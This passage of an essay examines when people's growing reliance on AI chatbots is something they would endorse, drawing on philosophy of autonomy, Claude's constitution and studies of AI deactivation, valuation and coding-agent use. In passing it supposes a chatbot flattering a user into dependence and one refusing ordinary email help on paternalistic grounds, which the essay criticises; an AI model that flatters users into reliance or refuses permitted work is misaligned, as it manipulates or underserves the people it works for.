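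The accounts can't show how common this was, because Cassee and colleagues deliberately did not count the students it happened to and left teams with serious conflicts out of the focus groups. Deadlines also pushed students towards AI, and some might have used it just as heavily in code they fully understood.

Several students also became less reliant on AI. One team had let AI write almost everything, and its project failed badly just before the first deadline. All its members then spent three hours watching a video course on the software framework they were using. Afterwards they could see where the AI was going wrong, and they used it more sparingly. Another student relied on AI less in the second half of the term after becoming more confident with the programming language.

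Three hours is much shorter than the recovery times in *The enrichment paradox*. But these students could already program and needed to learn only one new framework. The course team had also relaxed the deadlines and added a lecture and a lab on working with AI. A beginner who can't yet program, or an employee whose manager won't extend the deadline, would find it much harder to reverse their reliance in the same way.

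## When is growing reliance something a person would endorse?

The Victoria students who watched three hours of video wanted to depend on AI less. But many people would keep a dependence even if they could end it quickly. For example, a short-sighted person can't drive without glasses and isn't bothered by it.

A person who wears glasses depends on them, but wearing them doesn't weaken his eyes, so his reliance doesn't increase his need for them. People who use a calculator get less practice at long division and become slower at it, which gives them more reason to use the calculator, but hardly anyone minds. This loop can be strong with a trusted accountant. Every year she learns more about her client's affairs and he forgets more of the tax rules, until leaving her would take him weeks of work. He may know this and still be glad to rely on her.

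So neither dependence nor self-reinforcement is wrong in itself. The client's reliance on his accountant seems fine because he would stand by it if he thought about it. *Reflective endorsement* means standing by a preference after informed thought about it and how one came to have it. Philosophers have argued for half a century about what that thought has to include, and their answers can lead to different conclusions about the same person.

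The woman described earlier, whom we will call Ruth, began by asking a chatbot to polish an occasional difficult email. Two years later it drafts nearly everything she sends. Without it she writes more slowly and a little worse than she used to. Lately she has also started asking it how to handle her colleagues. She tells people that she is happy with the arrangement and never liked writing emails anyway.

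### Wanting to want the help

In *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971), the philosopher Harry Frankfurt separated ordinary desires from *second-order desires*, which are desires about one's own desires. A smoker may want a cigarette and also want not to want one. Frankfurt cared most about which desire a person wants to act on. He imagined a doctor who treats drug addicts and wants to feel their craving so that he can understand it, but doesn't want the craving to make him take the drug. Frankfurt used the word *wanton* for someone who doesn't care which of his desires he acts on, even if he is clever about getting what he wants.

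Lecture notes from Pomona College describe how Frankfurt applied this to three addicts. The unwilling addict hates his craving and takes the drug against his own will. The wanton addict has never considered whether he wants his craving. The willing addict is delighted with his. Because he would take the drug whatever he thought of the craving, Frankfurt denied that his will is free. But he held that the willing addict still takes the drug freely, because he is moved by the desire he wants to be moved by.

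Ruth could resemble any of them. If she opens the chatbot each morning wishing she could leave it alone, her use is a problem by her own standards. People who come to want an AI more while liking it less may be in this position. If she has never thought about whether she wants to rely on it, she is what Frankfurt calls a wanton, at least about emails, as most of us are about most of our tools. If she is glad to want the help, Frankfurt would count her use as her own, even if she couldn't stop.

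But the Pomona notes raise the question of whether it matters how a person's two levels of desire came to agree. Ruth may approve of her desire to rely on the chatbot because she thought about how she wants to spend her evenings. Or two years of the chatbot praising her for delegating may have produced both the desire and her approval of it. A test that looks only at how her desires fit together now would give the same result in both cases.

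A person's approval of a desire is sometimes less trustworthy than the desire itself. Colburn (2011), in *Autonomy and adaptive preferences*, discusses a case from the philosopher Marilyn Friedman. A woman whose upbringing taught her to obey her husband strongly wants not to wash the dishes, but she also has a strong higher-order desire to be rid of such disobedient wants. Most people would think her freer if she left the dishes in the sink. Similarly, Ruth's manager may have taught her that a good employee uses AI for everything. If so, her occasional wish to write to an old colleague in her own words may be a better guide than her considered view about relying on AI.

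### How the preference came about

In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the political theorist Jon Elster judged a preference mainly by how it was formed. The title comes from the fable of a fox who can't reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. The fox's new view of the grapes is an *adaptive preference*, one formed by adjusting to narrowed options, often without noticing. Elster contrasted this with *character planning*, in which someone sees that her options are limited and deliberately shapes her wants to fit them, as when a dancer with a ruined knee sets out to love teaching. He thought that forming adaptive preferences damages autonomy but character planning doesn't.

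In Ruth's early months with the chatbot, her options only grew. They narrowed later, once her own writing had slipped and she could no longer produce a good email by herself in ten minutes. If that was when she started saying that she had never liked writing emails, she sounds a good deal like the fox who called the grapes sour because he couldn't reach them. If she had decided at the start to let her email writing slip so that she could spend more time with clients, the narrowing was part of her plan.

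Colburn argues that the difference can't simply be a matter of awareness, because people form most of their preferences without noticing, including the wish to eat and the wish to sleep. He proposes that autonomy is reduced by *covert* influences, meaning those that explain a preference only while they stay hidden. The fox can't think "I call the grapes sour because I can't reach them" and still believe that they are sour. Colburn also borrows an example in which a cinema flashes single frames of ice cream during a film. The audience wants ice cream in the interval and supposes that this is because ice cream is nice. Anyone who learns about the frames may still want ice cream, but will need another reason for wanting it.

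The proposal helps to sort the mechanisms behind reliance loops. Habit seems fairly unobjectionable, because Ruth can know that she opens the chatbot out of habit and keep opening it for that reason. She can also acknowledge her lost skill ("I use it because I now write badly") and still treat it as a reason to use the chatbot. Flattery is more suspect. If she comes back because the chatbot keeps telling her how perceptive she is, she probably believes that she comes back for its good advice, and flattery usually loses some of its appeal for people who recognise it.

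Taken literally, though, Colburn's definition of covert influence also covers plain mistakes. A man who takes a detour because he wrongly thinks the bridge is closed would no longer have that reason if he discovered his error. Few people would say that he had lost his autonomy, and the same presumably goes for someone who uses a chatbot because she overestimates its speed. The definition may also miss too much, since a loop that runs on habit and lost skill can be severe without anything being covert. Colburn leaves room for this because he treats freedom from covert influence as necessary for independent judgment but doesn't claim that it is sufficient.

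Another approach is to tell the person how she acquired a trait and see whether she still accepts it. According to Christman, in *Autonomy, Self-Knowledge, and Liberal Legitimacy*, she is not autonomous with respect to the trait if learning this would lead her to disavow it. He imagines a revolutionary who discovers that she is devoted to her cause only because of a kidnapping and torture she had blocked from memory. If the discovery makes her reject her devotion, her autonomy is in question. The test depends on her attitude to the trait in light of its history. For example, a man can think his parents were too strict and still accept how he turned out.

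*History and Personal Autonomy* (Mele, 1993) quotes Christman's earlier version, which concerned the process more than the result. It requires that the person did not resist the development of the desire, or would not have resisted if she had paid attention to it. The two versions could easily lead to different conclusions about Ruth. If someone had shown her a film of the next two years before she began, she might have been appalled and cut back. If she saw the same film today, she might shrug, since the emails get written and she has her evenings free. A lot of reliance on AI may be unwelcome beforehand but acceptable afterward, and it isn't obvious which reaction should count.

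Christman's later standard requires only that the person isn't *alienated* from the trait, not that she approves of it wholeheartedly. Being alienated means wanting to reject the trait and resist its pull like that of an outside force. Ruth can miss her old prose a little and still meet this standard. But Christman adds that an autonomous person must be able to change the traits she does reject, so an addict who fully understands his situation but can't change it is not autonomous. If Ruth came to dislike her reliance, then, reflecting on it would be useful to her only if she could regain her writing skill without great difficulty, say in a few weeks.

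### What she could still do

Everything so far rests on Ruth's own attitudes. The economist Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum distrusted attitudes as a measure of how people are doing, because people often come to accept bad circumstances. *The capability approach and adaptive preferences*, by the philosopher Ingrid Robeyns, describes such people as having higher subjective wellbeing than their objective circumstances warrant. Nussbaum wrote about severely malnourished women in Andhra Pradesh, India, who had no reliable clean water but apparently felt no anger about their situation until a government programme encouraged them to see it differently.

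Sen and Nussbaum looked instead at *capabilities*, a person's real opportunities to do and be things she has reason to value. In Sen's best-known example, a man who fasts and a man who starves may eat equally little, but the man who fasts could eat. Leaving a letter to the chatbot is like fasting if Ruth can still write a decent one herself, but closer to starving if she can't, even if she says she doesn't mind.

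That comparison needs care, because a person's capabilities can include what she does with help. A wheelchair user can get around town, and a short-sighted man can see with glasses. By the same reasoning, someone with dependable access to a chatbot can send good letters. She has lost a capability only if her access is unreliable, or if part of the value lies in doing the task herself. The second is probably true of condolence letters, since most people would rather receive a few clumsy sentences written by a friend than a graceful page written by her chatbot.

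Nobody can preserve every ability, so people have to decide which ones matter. Nussbaum proposed ten central capabilities. One is practical reason, the ability to form a conception of the good and reflect critically on how to plan one's life. Writing emails is not on the list. On this view, Ruth can let her writing skills decline without much worry. She has more reason to protect her ability to decide how to treat the people she works with, and she has recently begun to hand those decisions over to AI.

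Adapted preferences can also deserve respect. The philosopher Donald Bruckner has argued that many are fully rational, and that the person's own appraisal should help to tell the good ones from the bad. A man who failed to get into medical school and grew to love nursing isn't fooling himself merely because he first wanted to be a doctor.

Serene Khader, a philosopher who writes about development work with women in poor countries, proposed a more demanding test. She argues that outsiders should suspect a preference when it conflicts with a person's basic flourishing, when it formed in conditions that were bad for flourishing, and when the person would probably revise it after some thought and exposure to better conditions. Ruth's wish to have her emails drafted hardly conflicts with basic flourishing, so by this standard it deserves respect, even if it is a case of sour grapes. There is more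 reason to suspect the preference of a lonely man who no longer wants human friends after a year on a companion app. Even then, Khader would want outsiders to begin by asking him about it, because what looks like resignation is often a sensible choice among poor options, and the app may be the best part of his week if the alternative is being alone.

Her last condition at least suggests improving his options to see whether his preference changes. A short talk with a stranger seemed to change the preferences of many of Shi's participants, but a man who had spent a year alone might need much more.

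### Letting something else choose

When Ruth asks how to handle a colleague, she delegates a choice as well as a task, which many people find more disturbing than delegating a task alone. Cass Sunstein, a legal scholar, defended delegating choices in *Choosing Not to Choose* (2015). People who are short of time, know little about pension funds, or dread a particular decision leave the choice to a doctor, a spouse or a default setting. Making them choose for the sake of their autonomy overrides their choice not to, so insisting on active choice can itself be paternalistic.

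Sunstein accepted that people learn by choosing and lose that learning when they delegate. The loss is trivial for a choice someone faces once, such as which boiler to install in a house she plans to sell. It is much larger for a problem she will face every week until she retires, such as disagreements with colleagues.

In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), the legal philosopher Joseph Raz argued that one party normally has authority over a person if she would act better on the reasons that already apply to her by following its directives than by working things out for herself. Raz was writing mainly about law and government, and a chatbot gives advice rather than orders, but his condition is useful for anyone deciding whether to defer. It applies subject by subject, so someone can reasonably defer to her doctor about a dose and ignore his views on whom she should marry.

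Suppose Ruth's disagreements always come down to two options, and she picks the better one 70% of the time while the chatbot picks it 80% of the time. If she takes its advice only when she already agrees with it, she will still be right only 70% of the time. To reach 80%, she has to let its judgment replace her own, even when it looks wrong to her. She could do better still if she knew which cases she judges better than the chatbot does. Raz held that authority works this way, with a directive replacing a person's own weighing of reasons rather than adding one more consideration to it.

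In a reliance loop, Ruth's own judgment gets worse as she defers. After two years, she is right only 60% of the time when she decides alone. The chatbot's advantage has grown from 10 points to 20, so by Raz's condition she has a better reason to defer than when she started. If practice would have brought her to 85%, above the chatbot's 80%, she could by now have had no reason to defer. Each decision to follow the chatbot can therefore meet the condition even if the whole series leaves her worse off. A fairer comparison would include how well she would have decided had she kept practicing, which nobody can observe.

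In later work Raz added that deference is justified only where getting the answer right matters more than deciding for oneself. That seems true of choosing a pension fund, and much less true of writing an apology. Colburn notes that Raz also thought of an autonomous person as part author of his own life. The two ideas are compatible if people defer on things they only want done well and decide for themselves on things they want to be their own. But it takes judgment to tell which things are which, and Ruth could ask the chatbot to make that judgment too.

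### When the judge has changed

Relying on AI may change how a person judges that reliance. Suppose Ruth has had a chatbot draft her letters for two years. She may no longer notice that they have become bland. She also has a motive to approve of the arrangement, because it would be tedious to undo. She may even ask the chatbot whether she relies on it too much, and accept its answer. Her approval is then weak evidence that the arrangement is good for her.

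Her earlier approval isn't much better. Two years ago she didn't know what living this way would be like, or how it would change what she cared about. The philosopher L. A. Paul calls experiences that change people in both these ways *transformative*, and argues that we can't make decisions about them in the ordinary way, by imagining the outcomes and picking the one we prefer. People can also be bad at predicting how much they will use AI, as Yu's participants were.

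Mele noticed a small version of this gap in Christman's early conditions. They required rational reflection on how a desire developed, but did not require the person to still be rational now. Christman told Mele that he wanted to require current rationality too. Christman's later account also excludes reflection under distorting factors, such as drugs, intimidation, or an education that severely limits the chance to raise questions. The dispute is over whether two years with an agreeable chatbot counts as such a factor.

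However, if every influence on a person's judgment disqualified it, nobody could endorse anything that had affected them much, including their education. A man who has learned to love opera is glad that he learned, and nobody dismisses his opinion because the lessons changed his taste. A change plausibly damages judgment when it leaves a person unable to compare what they have now with the alternative. The opera lover can still listen to the songs he used to like. If Ruth can neither write a good letter nor recognise one, she has no standard by which to judge the chatbot's letters.

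This also explains why calculators are an easy case. Nobody needs to be able to divide 4,212 by 39 to decide whether to own a calculator, so losing that skill doesn't make anyone worse at deciding. Drafting routine emails is mostly like that. Deciding how to treat people is different, because Ruth would use that same ability to judge the chatbot's advice, so her approval is decent evidence about the emails but much weaker evidence about the advice.

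One remedy is to ask Ruth more than once, perhaps before she starts, while she is using AI heavily, and after a month without it. If she approves each time, that is better evidence than any single answer. But the same bias, such as a lifelong dislike of effort, might affect all her answers. A month may also be too short for her writing skills to recover, so she would be comparing the chatbot with herself at her worst. And if her answers differ, someone has to decide which one to believe. She knew the least when she gave the first, but the loop may have shaped the last.

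Other people can help Ruth judge how she has changed. A colleague who has kept her emails, for example, can see whether they have become duller. But some observers have an interest in the answer. The husband in Friedman's example would no doubt say that his obedient wife was doing very well, and Ruth's manager likes prompt replies. Her friends may use the same chatbot and have changed in the same way. John Stuart Mill thought that the best judges of two pleasures are people who know both, which here would mean people who have worked for a long time with AI and without it. They are worth asking, although they chose for themselves whether to keep using AI, which may bias the comparison, and in twenty years there may be few people who first learned to write without it. Outsiders can also tell Ruth how well she writes much more easily than how much that should matter to her.

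The most promising remedy is to protect the abilities a person needs to judge her own reliance. Ruth might write one email in five herself and decide what she thinks about a quarrel before asking the chatbot. She would then keep some idea of what she was giving up, without having to decide now whether giving it up was right. But practice takes time, and it would be absurd to require it for everything people delegate. The accountant's client shouldn't have to do his own tax return every fifth year to show that he uses an accountant by choice. And even if Ruth keeps the ability to manage without the chatbot, that doesn't show she is right to keep using it. The remedy makes most sense for abilities she needs to judge her reliance, and for losses she would find hard to reverse.

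### Who speaks for the reflective self

Asking what a person "would endorse" means imagining a calmer, better-informed version of her, and other people may be eager to speak for that version. Isaiah Berlin warned in 1958 that someone who claims to know what your true self wants can overrule what you actually say and call the result freedom. A minor example would be a chatbot that irritated Ruth by declining to write her email on the grounds that a wiser Ruth would want the practice.

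Reflection doesn't always improve matters either. Christman, who defends it, describes someone who announces at breakfast that she has been reconsidering her relationship. Even if she has concluded that she is more committed than ever, her partner may be badly shaken. Christman also discusses Thomas Hardy's Jude, who tells himself on reflection that he feels only a friend's concern for his cousin Sue, though his fits of jealousy suggest otherwise. Ruth's conclusion that she ought to write her own emails might be no wiser than Jude's. It could come from guilt about having an easier life, picked up from a newspaper column.

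Christman responds, in an argument about political legitimacy, that we should treat people as the representatives of their own values even though their self-knowledge is patchy. That seems a sound rule for chatbots as well. A chatbot following it could still tell Ruth that people who delegate all their writing may get worse at it, or offer her a version that comments on her drafts. Refusing would need much stronger evidence about what she really wants, because she can't ignore a refusal the way she can ignore a misjudged offer.

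### The standard in Claude's constitution

Anthropic published *Claude's Constitution* in January 2026 and uses it to train its chatbot, Claude. In it, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues write that Claude should not encourage excessive engagement or reliance on itself where this isn't in the person's genuine interest. They consider reliance acceptable if it is the kind "that a person would endorse on reflection". For example, someone who asks for a piece of code may not want to learn how to write it. The case changes if the person has said that they want to improve, or if Claude can reasonably infer that dependence isn't in their interest. If someone relies on Claude for emotional support, Claude can provide it while showing that it cares about the person having other good sources of support.

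In a separate passage on relying on AI for information and advice, Anthropic considers it healthy to depend on a good doctor or an encyclopedia without being able to check what they tell us, provided that the source is reliable and we would trust it less if it weren't. This is close to Raz's condition, but it usefully adds that Ruth should be in a position to stop trusting the chatbot if it gets worse, as well as being right to trust it now.

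The document's rule of thumb for manipulation is close to Christman's. An influence is a red flag if Claude wouldn't be comfortable disclosing it, or if the person would be upset to learn about it. The document also cautions against paternalism. It says Claude should respect people's right to make decisions about their own lives, and it counts moralising as disrespectful.

These are sensible aims, and the code example gets the most common case right. The document says much less about how to apply the standard when a person changes. It doesn't specify whether the judge should be Ruth before she began, Ruth today, or Ruth after a month off, or what she would need to know, such as that two years of delegating may have weakened her skills. Its general remark that AI should help people "to reflect in ways they would endorse" doesn't resolve this, because someone whose judgment had drifted might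 endorse a way of reflecting shaped by that drift.

The standard also combines what a person would endorse with what is in their interest, and the two can conflict. Ruth might think carefully and decide to keep a dependence that is bad for her career. Anthropic hopes Claude can draw on humanity's accumulated wisdom about being a good presence in someone's life, which includes avoiding both flattery and moralising. That will often help Claude with tone, but not with deciding whether to mention her career.

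The most serious gap is probably between endorsing a single request and endorsing the whole pattern. Ruth would endorse almost any one of her requests, because getting help with a single email is harmless, but she might not endorse the two years of requests taken together. A chatbot that assesses one request at a time would approve every step of a decline like the one in Huang and Vishnoi's model. To assess the pattern, Claude would need to remember Ruth's earlier requests and know something about the writing she does elsewhere.

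For risky questions, Anthropic suggests that Claude imagine 1,000 different people sending the same message and choose the best policy for all of them. The same exercise could be applied to reliance. Of 1,000 people who ask for an email, perhaps 950 just want the email, and 50 are losing an ability they would be sorry to lose. A brief offer of feedback on their own draft, made once and easy to turn off, might help the 50 without bothering the others much. A lecture would annoy the 950, and saying nothing would fail the 50. These numbers are invented, and the right policy depends on the real ones, which Anthropic is in a position to estimate. Anthropic also describes Claude as central to its commercial success, which gives outsiders a reason to want to see its estimates.

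## How can one tell, in practice, a harmful loop from chosen delegation?

To help the 50 people in 1,000 who are losing an ability they value, Anthropic would first have to tell them apart from the 950 who just want an email written. An employer has the same problem, and so does a user worried about herself. Nobody can directly observe what a person would endorse on reflection, but people in a harmful loop should tend to fail certain tests that people who have chosen to delegate should tend to pass.

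| Test | What it measures | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| A break from AI, then free choice | How far past use drives present use | Use starts low after the break and climbs back |
| Predicted against actual use | Whether people know their own behaviour | Use keeps exceeding the prediction |
| Demand for limits | Whether people use AI more than they want to | They set a limit and keep overriding it |
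| Price to give AI up | What losing access would cost them | The first month costs far more than later ones |
| Unaided performance | Lost or missing skill | A drop that dismays them |
| Worse AI or changed stakes | Whether they delegate for good reasons | They delegate and check exactly as before |
| Tasks they keep | Whether they have made a choice they can explain | No list, or a list that their use contradicts |

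None of these is enough alone. A person may be happy with the loop that a break reveals, and someone who wishes for limits may be unhappy for reasons unrelated to a loop.

### A break, then a free choice

This test involves logging a person's AI use for a few weeks, having them stop for at least two, and then letting them choose freely while the logging continues. If use starts low and climbs back over the following weeks, past use was probably increasing present use. If it stays low, the person may have learned that they can manage without AI. An immediate return to the old level is the hardest result to interpret, because it could reflect a stable preference, a lost skill that the break did not restore, or a boss who expects the same output as before.

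*AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar experiment. The researchers randomly assigned 625 American ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either 14 days or one day, and used a browser extension to block more than 30 assistants. Two weeks after the study, the 14-day group reported spending less time on AI than the one-day group. But 326 people also shared their ChatGPT records, which showed no significant difference in time spent (p = 0.80). The 14-day group may have cut back on other assistants, which the records did not cover, or may only have believed they had cut back. This test is therefore better run with usage logs than with self-reports.

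Zhao and colleagues recruited only people who would give up AI for $40 a week. This excluded people who could not face stopping, so the experiment is weak evidence against a strong habit. At the follow-up, the 14-day group felt more competent and more autonomous than the one-day group, though neither difference had appeared at the end of the break. It is therefore worth asking people what they think of their AI use some weeks after a break as well as on its last day.

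### Predictions and limits

Someone who has chosen to delegate should know roughly how much they delegate. One check is to have them predict what share of each kind of task they will hand over next month, then compare the prediction with the logs. One wrong prediction means little, since a deadline or a new model can increase use. Predicting too low three times in a row, despite seeing the result each time, is stronger evidence of a harmful loop. Accurate predictions don't rule out a problem, because someone can correctly predict that they will open a chatbot 40 times tomorrow and still wish they wouldn't.

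Wanting limits on AI use can show that a person wishes to rely on it less. The phone users in Allcott's experiment kept limits on their own apps although nobody paid them to. A daily time limit would suit AI less well, because the work still has to be done when the chatbot is off. It would be better to require the user to write a draft first, or to block the chatbot for one kind of task. Some people will try such a limit out of curiosity, so the more useful evidence is whether they keep it after the first few weeks or repeatedly override it. Declining a limit is ambiguous, because the person may be content, may not have noticed a problem, or may have a workload that leaves no room for limits.

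### The price of giving AI up

Economists often value a free product by asking how much money people would need to go without it. Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026), in *What is Generative AI Worth?*, asked 1,908 American users in March 2026 whether they would give up all AI tools for a month for a randomly chosen sum between $1 and $500. They estimate that users would need $124.50 on average, up from $98 in July 2025. The median was about $11, so half of users would apparently stop for a month for that much or less, while 12% turned down even $500.

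A high price, like frequent return visits, can reflect either usefulness or dependence. Brynjolfsson and colleagues acknowledge that they do not account for "digital addiction" or lost expertise. The rise in price doesn't distinguish usefulness from dependence either, because AI improved over the same months. Nguyen's update, *What is generative AI worth?*, reports that individual valuations fell slightly between March and July 2026. We wouldn't expect this decline if everyone's need were steadily growing, but newcomers who value AI less may have pulled the average down.

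Asking people how much they would have to be paid to give up AI for a month, and how much for a year, would be more informative. If they need AI because of habit or a rusty skill, the first month without it should be the hardest, so their price for a year should be much less than 12 times their price for a month. If AI is simply better at the work, the price should be about the same for every month. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suspect that the price for a year may be more than 12 times the price for a month. That could happen if people expect to get through a single month by putting tasks off, which would hide some of the difficulty of adjusting.

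The offers in these surveys were also hypothetical, and people may answer differently when they really have to stop. *Measuring Social Media Network Effects* (2025) shows a cheap way to fix this. Its respondents chose between cash and Instagram at a series of prices, knowing that the researchers would pick one in 150 of them for a chance to be paid for following through on a choice.

### Working without it

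One can test unaided performance by occasionally giving the person a typical task to do without AI and having someone who does not know how the work was produced mark it. The best comparison is with their own work from before they used AI. If there is none, the work of similar colleagues who rarely use AI is a fair substitute.

A bad first day without AI doesn't prove that someone has lost a skill. Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!*, asked ten frequent users of language models in South Korea to work without them for four days and keep a diary. The participants put tasks off, found web searches tiresome, and often underestimated how long things would take. A junior developer said he couldn't catch even a bug. Oh and colleagues interpret these difficulties as signs that people had reorganised their work around AI, not that they had lost skills. But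 all ten participants said that AI had held back their skills, and a four-day diary with no earlier measure of performance can't show which explanation is right.

Repeating the test would help. Someone who has only lost a routine should recover within days, while someone who is out of practice should improve over weeks. Someone who never learned the skill will need teaching. One student in the diary study said that she had never done a certain coding task without ChatGPT, and would not have joined the study if she had needed to do it that week.

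A person may also not care if their performance falls. During the four days, a graduate student in computer science decided that she did not need to put effort into learning to code, because she was a researcher and not a developer. Her judgment is more credible than the same remark from someone who had never stopped using AI, because she made it after trying to work without it.

### Reasons for delegating

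People who delegate for good reasons should delegate less when they can see that the AI has got worse at a task. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026) measures reliance by having participants bid part of a fixed sum of real money for the chance to use an AI tool on a task, with a 50-cent reward if they succeeded. Someone who bid just as much after watching the tool fail at similar tasks would seem to be ignoring its quality. An employer could get similar evidence by openly moving staff to a cheaper model and seeing which tasks they go back to doing themselves.

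A person who has lost a skill may sensibly keep delegating, even to a worse AI than before, because it still outperforms her. Her response to a change in stakes is even easier to misread, because when a mistake would be serious, she should delegate more if the AI is better than she is and less if it is worse. The warning sign is that her behavior stays the same when the stakes change, for example if she spends the same five seconds checking a contract as a lunch invitation.

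The last test is to ask people which tasks they keep for themselves and why, before anyone looks at the logs. Many people can make this distinction. For *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026) surveyed 289 American adults. Each rated nine of 45 scenarios in which an AI agent did something for them. Respondents were more willing to hand over communication and travel than health or professional work. Those who thought automating an activity would make it less fulfilling wanted less automation. Many were happy for AI to do much of a task as long as they kept some oversight or the final say.

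It is easier to say in a survey which tasks one would delegate to AI than to stick to that choice when busy. Wheeler and colleagues also found that people who had already used AI for a task wanted to automate it more, though this association alone doesn't show a loop. People's stated reasons for delegating are imperfect evidence too, since articulate people can invent reasons afterwards and others may delegate wisely without being able to explain why. It helps to compare the tasks a person says they would delegate or keep with logs of their AI use, and to ask what would make them change their mind about a task.

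### Two workers who delegate 70% of their writing

Nadia and Tom are invented, as are all the figures about them. Both write reports and funding applications for a housing charity, and both delegate 70% of their writing to AI.

| Test | Nadia | Tom |
|---|---|---|
| Share delegated in the first two weeks after a two-week break | 68% | 42% |
| Share delegated in the fifth and sixth weeks after it | 70% | 66% |
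| Predicted share for an ordinary month, then actual share | 70%, 71% | 50%, 70% |
| Limit on own use | Turned it down | Set one, overrode it on 12 days out of 20 |
| Price of a month without AI | $400 | $400 |
| Mark for an unaided report, two years ago and now | 74, 71 | 73, 58 |
| Share delegated to a visibly worse AI | 35% | 67% |
| Tasks kept | Tenants' stories, and anything she will have to defend in a meeting | "The important ones" |

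Nadia seems to have chosen to delegate. She went straight back to AI after the break, but she can still write well without it, and she took back half of the work when the AI got worse.

After the break, Tom's share goes from 42% to 59% to 66%, as it would with a feedback strength of 0.4 per fortnight. If that is the strength, about 28 of his 70 percentage points come from his own earlier use. This feedback alone would not make the loop harmful, but Tom also uses AI more than he expects to and fails when he tries to stop himself, so something is wrong by his own standards.

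Both ask for $400, Nadia because she would have to work several evenings to keep up and Tom because he dreads a blank page. Someone who knew only their prices and their 70% could not tell them apart.

Their colleague Amina, who is also invented, is harder to classify. After the break she immediately returned to 70%. She predicts her use accurately, wants no limit, and gives clear reasons for the tasks she keeps. But her mark for an unaided report has fallen from 75 to 55, and she still gives 69% of her writing to the AI when it is the worse one.

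Amina's two failures have a common cause, so it would be a mistake to count passes and place her close to Nadia. If the worse AI produces reports that would earn a 62, it still writes better than she does, so she has good reason to keep using it, and using it keeps her out of practice. This loop works through her writing skill, and a two-week break was too short to reveal it.

Whether the loop is harmful depends largely on what she thinks when she learns about it. The charity could show her the two unaided reports and estimate what recovery would take, perhaps three months of writing every third report herself. If she would still rather spend the time with tenants, she has chosen to delegate, though the charity should plan for an outage. If she is dismayed, the loop is harmful even though she passed most of the tests. Before giving her answer much weight, the charity should check that she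 can still tell good reports from bad ones, for instance by having her rank a few without telling her who wrote them.

### Developers who did not want to work without AI

METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, accidentally ran something like the price test. In August 2025 it began an experiment that included 57 experienced open-source developers, whom it paid $50 an hour. They listed tasks they planned to do on their own projects, and METR decided at random which ones they could use AI for. Some developers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI. In surveys, 30% to 50% said they were holding back some tasks for the same reason, and one developer finished none of the tasks that excluded AI.

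If developers who refuse to work without AI are in a harmful loop, using it has made unaided work harder or more unpleasant for them. One developer compared working without AI to crossing a city on foot after getting used to taking an Uber, which sounds like a shifted reference point. METR's earlier study, from the first half of 2025, found that AI made experienced developers about 19% slower. The Next Web's report on developers who refuse to work without AI concluded that they depended on it more than the evidence of its benefits justified.

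On the learning reading, the developers had noticed that the tools had changed. Many of them took up coding agents during 2025. Another developer avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours without it. At METR's rate of $50 an hour, down from $150 in the earlier study, the extra 18 hours would have earned $900, a poor offer for anyone whose time is worth more. METR thinks the pay cut probably contributed, but that developers held back mainly because they expected more from AI.

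The learning explanation fits the refusals better. Developers seem to have held back the tasks on which they expected AI to help most. If they had simply become unwilling to work without AI, they should also have avoided tasks on which it helped little.

Their expectations may still have been too high. In a separate survey by METR (2026), respondents estimated that AI had multiplied the value of their work by 2 as of March 2026, up from 1.3 a year earlier. METR tentatively doubts the size of these figures, and its own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group. If developers refused because they overrated AI, they made a mistake, but it would be part of a loop only if using AI had caused them to overrate it.

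METR's speed measurements can't distinguish a harmful loop from chosen delegation. Among the ten developers who took part in both studies, tasks in the later study took an estimated 18% less time with AI than without it, with a margin of error from 38% less to 9% more. But because the comparison is with their work without AI, the estimated speedup would also grow if they had become slower at working alone. To check for this, METR could pay them to do a fixed set of tasks without AI at regular intervals and see whether their times get longer. It is already considering fixed tasks and higher pay for other reasons.

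### Approving more and interrupting more

Claude Code is Anthropic's coding agent, which edits files and runs commands on a user's computer. By default it asked for permission before each action, but users could let it approve everything automatically. According to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), people with fewer than 50 sessions behind them used full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and people with around 750 used it in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted Claude more, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. (A turn is one stretch of work by Claude.)

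On the loop reading, each uneventful session makes the next check feel more pointless, so people approve more without looking, understand less of the code, and become less able to check it. Experienced users' more frequent interruptions don't refute this reading, because these users may interrupt more only because they set harder tasks, as Anthropic acknowledges. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* also plays down the increase in interruptions, and even experienced users let about 91% of turns run without interrupting.

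Anthropic favours the learning reading, in which users stop approving every step and instead watch the work and step in when something goes wrong. Its sample of 500,000 interruptions gives this some support. In 32% of them, users supplied missing technical context or a correction. In another 14%, they had received enough help to carry on alone or wanted to take the next step themselves, which is the opposite of delegating more. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) fits both readings. Users approved 97% of permission requests, many apparently by reflex, but rejected 39% of the plans Claude showed them.

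Data on users' expertise provide better evidence that delegation can reflect learning. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) used a model to rate how well users understood their tasks in about 400,000 sessions. Claude typically took 12 actions per prompt from an expert, compared with five per prompt from a novice. Sessions with at least intermediate expertise ended in verified success 28% to 33% of the time, compared with 15% for novices. If people delegated mainly because they lacked skill, we would expect novices to delegate the most. But the ratings measure expertise only at the time of each session, so they can't show whether experts who delegate this much will still be experts in three years.

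A more basic problem with comparing new and experienced users is that they may be different people. The data on automatic approval cover users who signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published them five months later, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions had averaged about five a day. Such people may have wanted more automation from the start, and they also did their later sessions with newer models. Following the same users over time would help. Anthropic could also check whether experienced users interrupt more often when Claude is making mistakes than when it is doing well. Their higher interruption rate is reassuring only if they do, because that would mean they are supervising it.

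### Questionnaires about dependence

A questionnaire is much cheaper than any of these tests. Alqahtani (2026), in *AI dependency and academic self-efficacy among university students*, used nine items adapted from a longer AI Dependence Scale. They asked students whether they

- found academic tasks difficult to complete without AI
- relied on it to organise thoughts or write text
- preferred its explanations to working things out
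- felt less confident without its confirmation
- thought their critical thinking had weakened
- felt uncomfortable when it was unavailable
- felt anxious doing tasks without it
- found it hard to cut down
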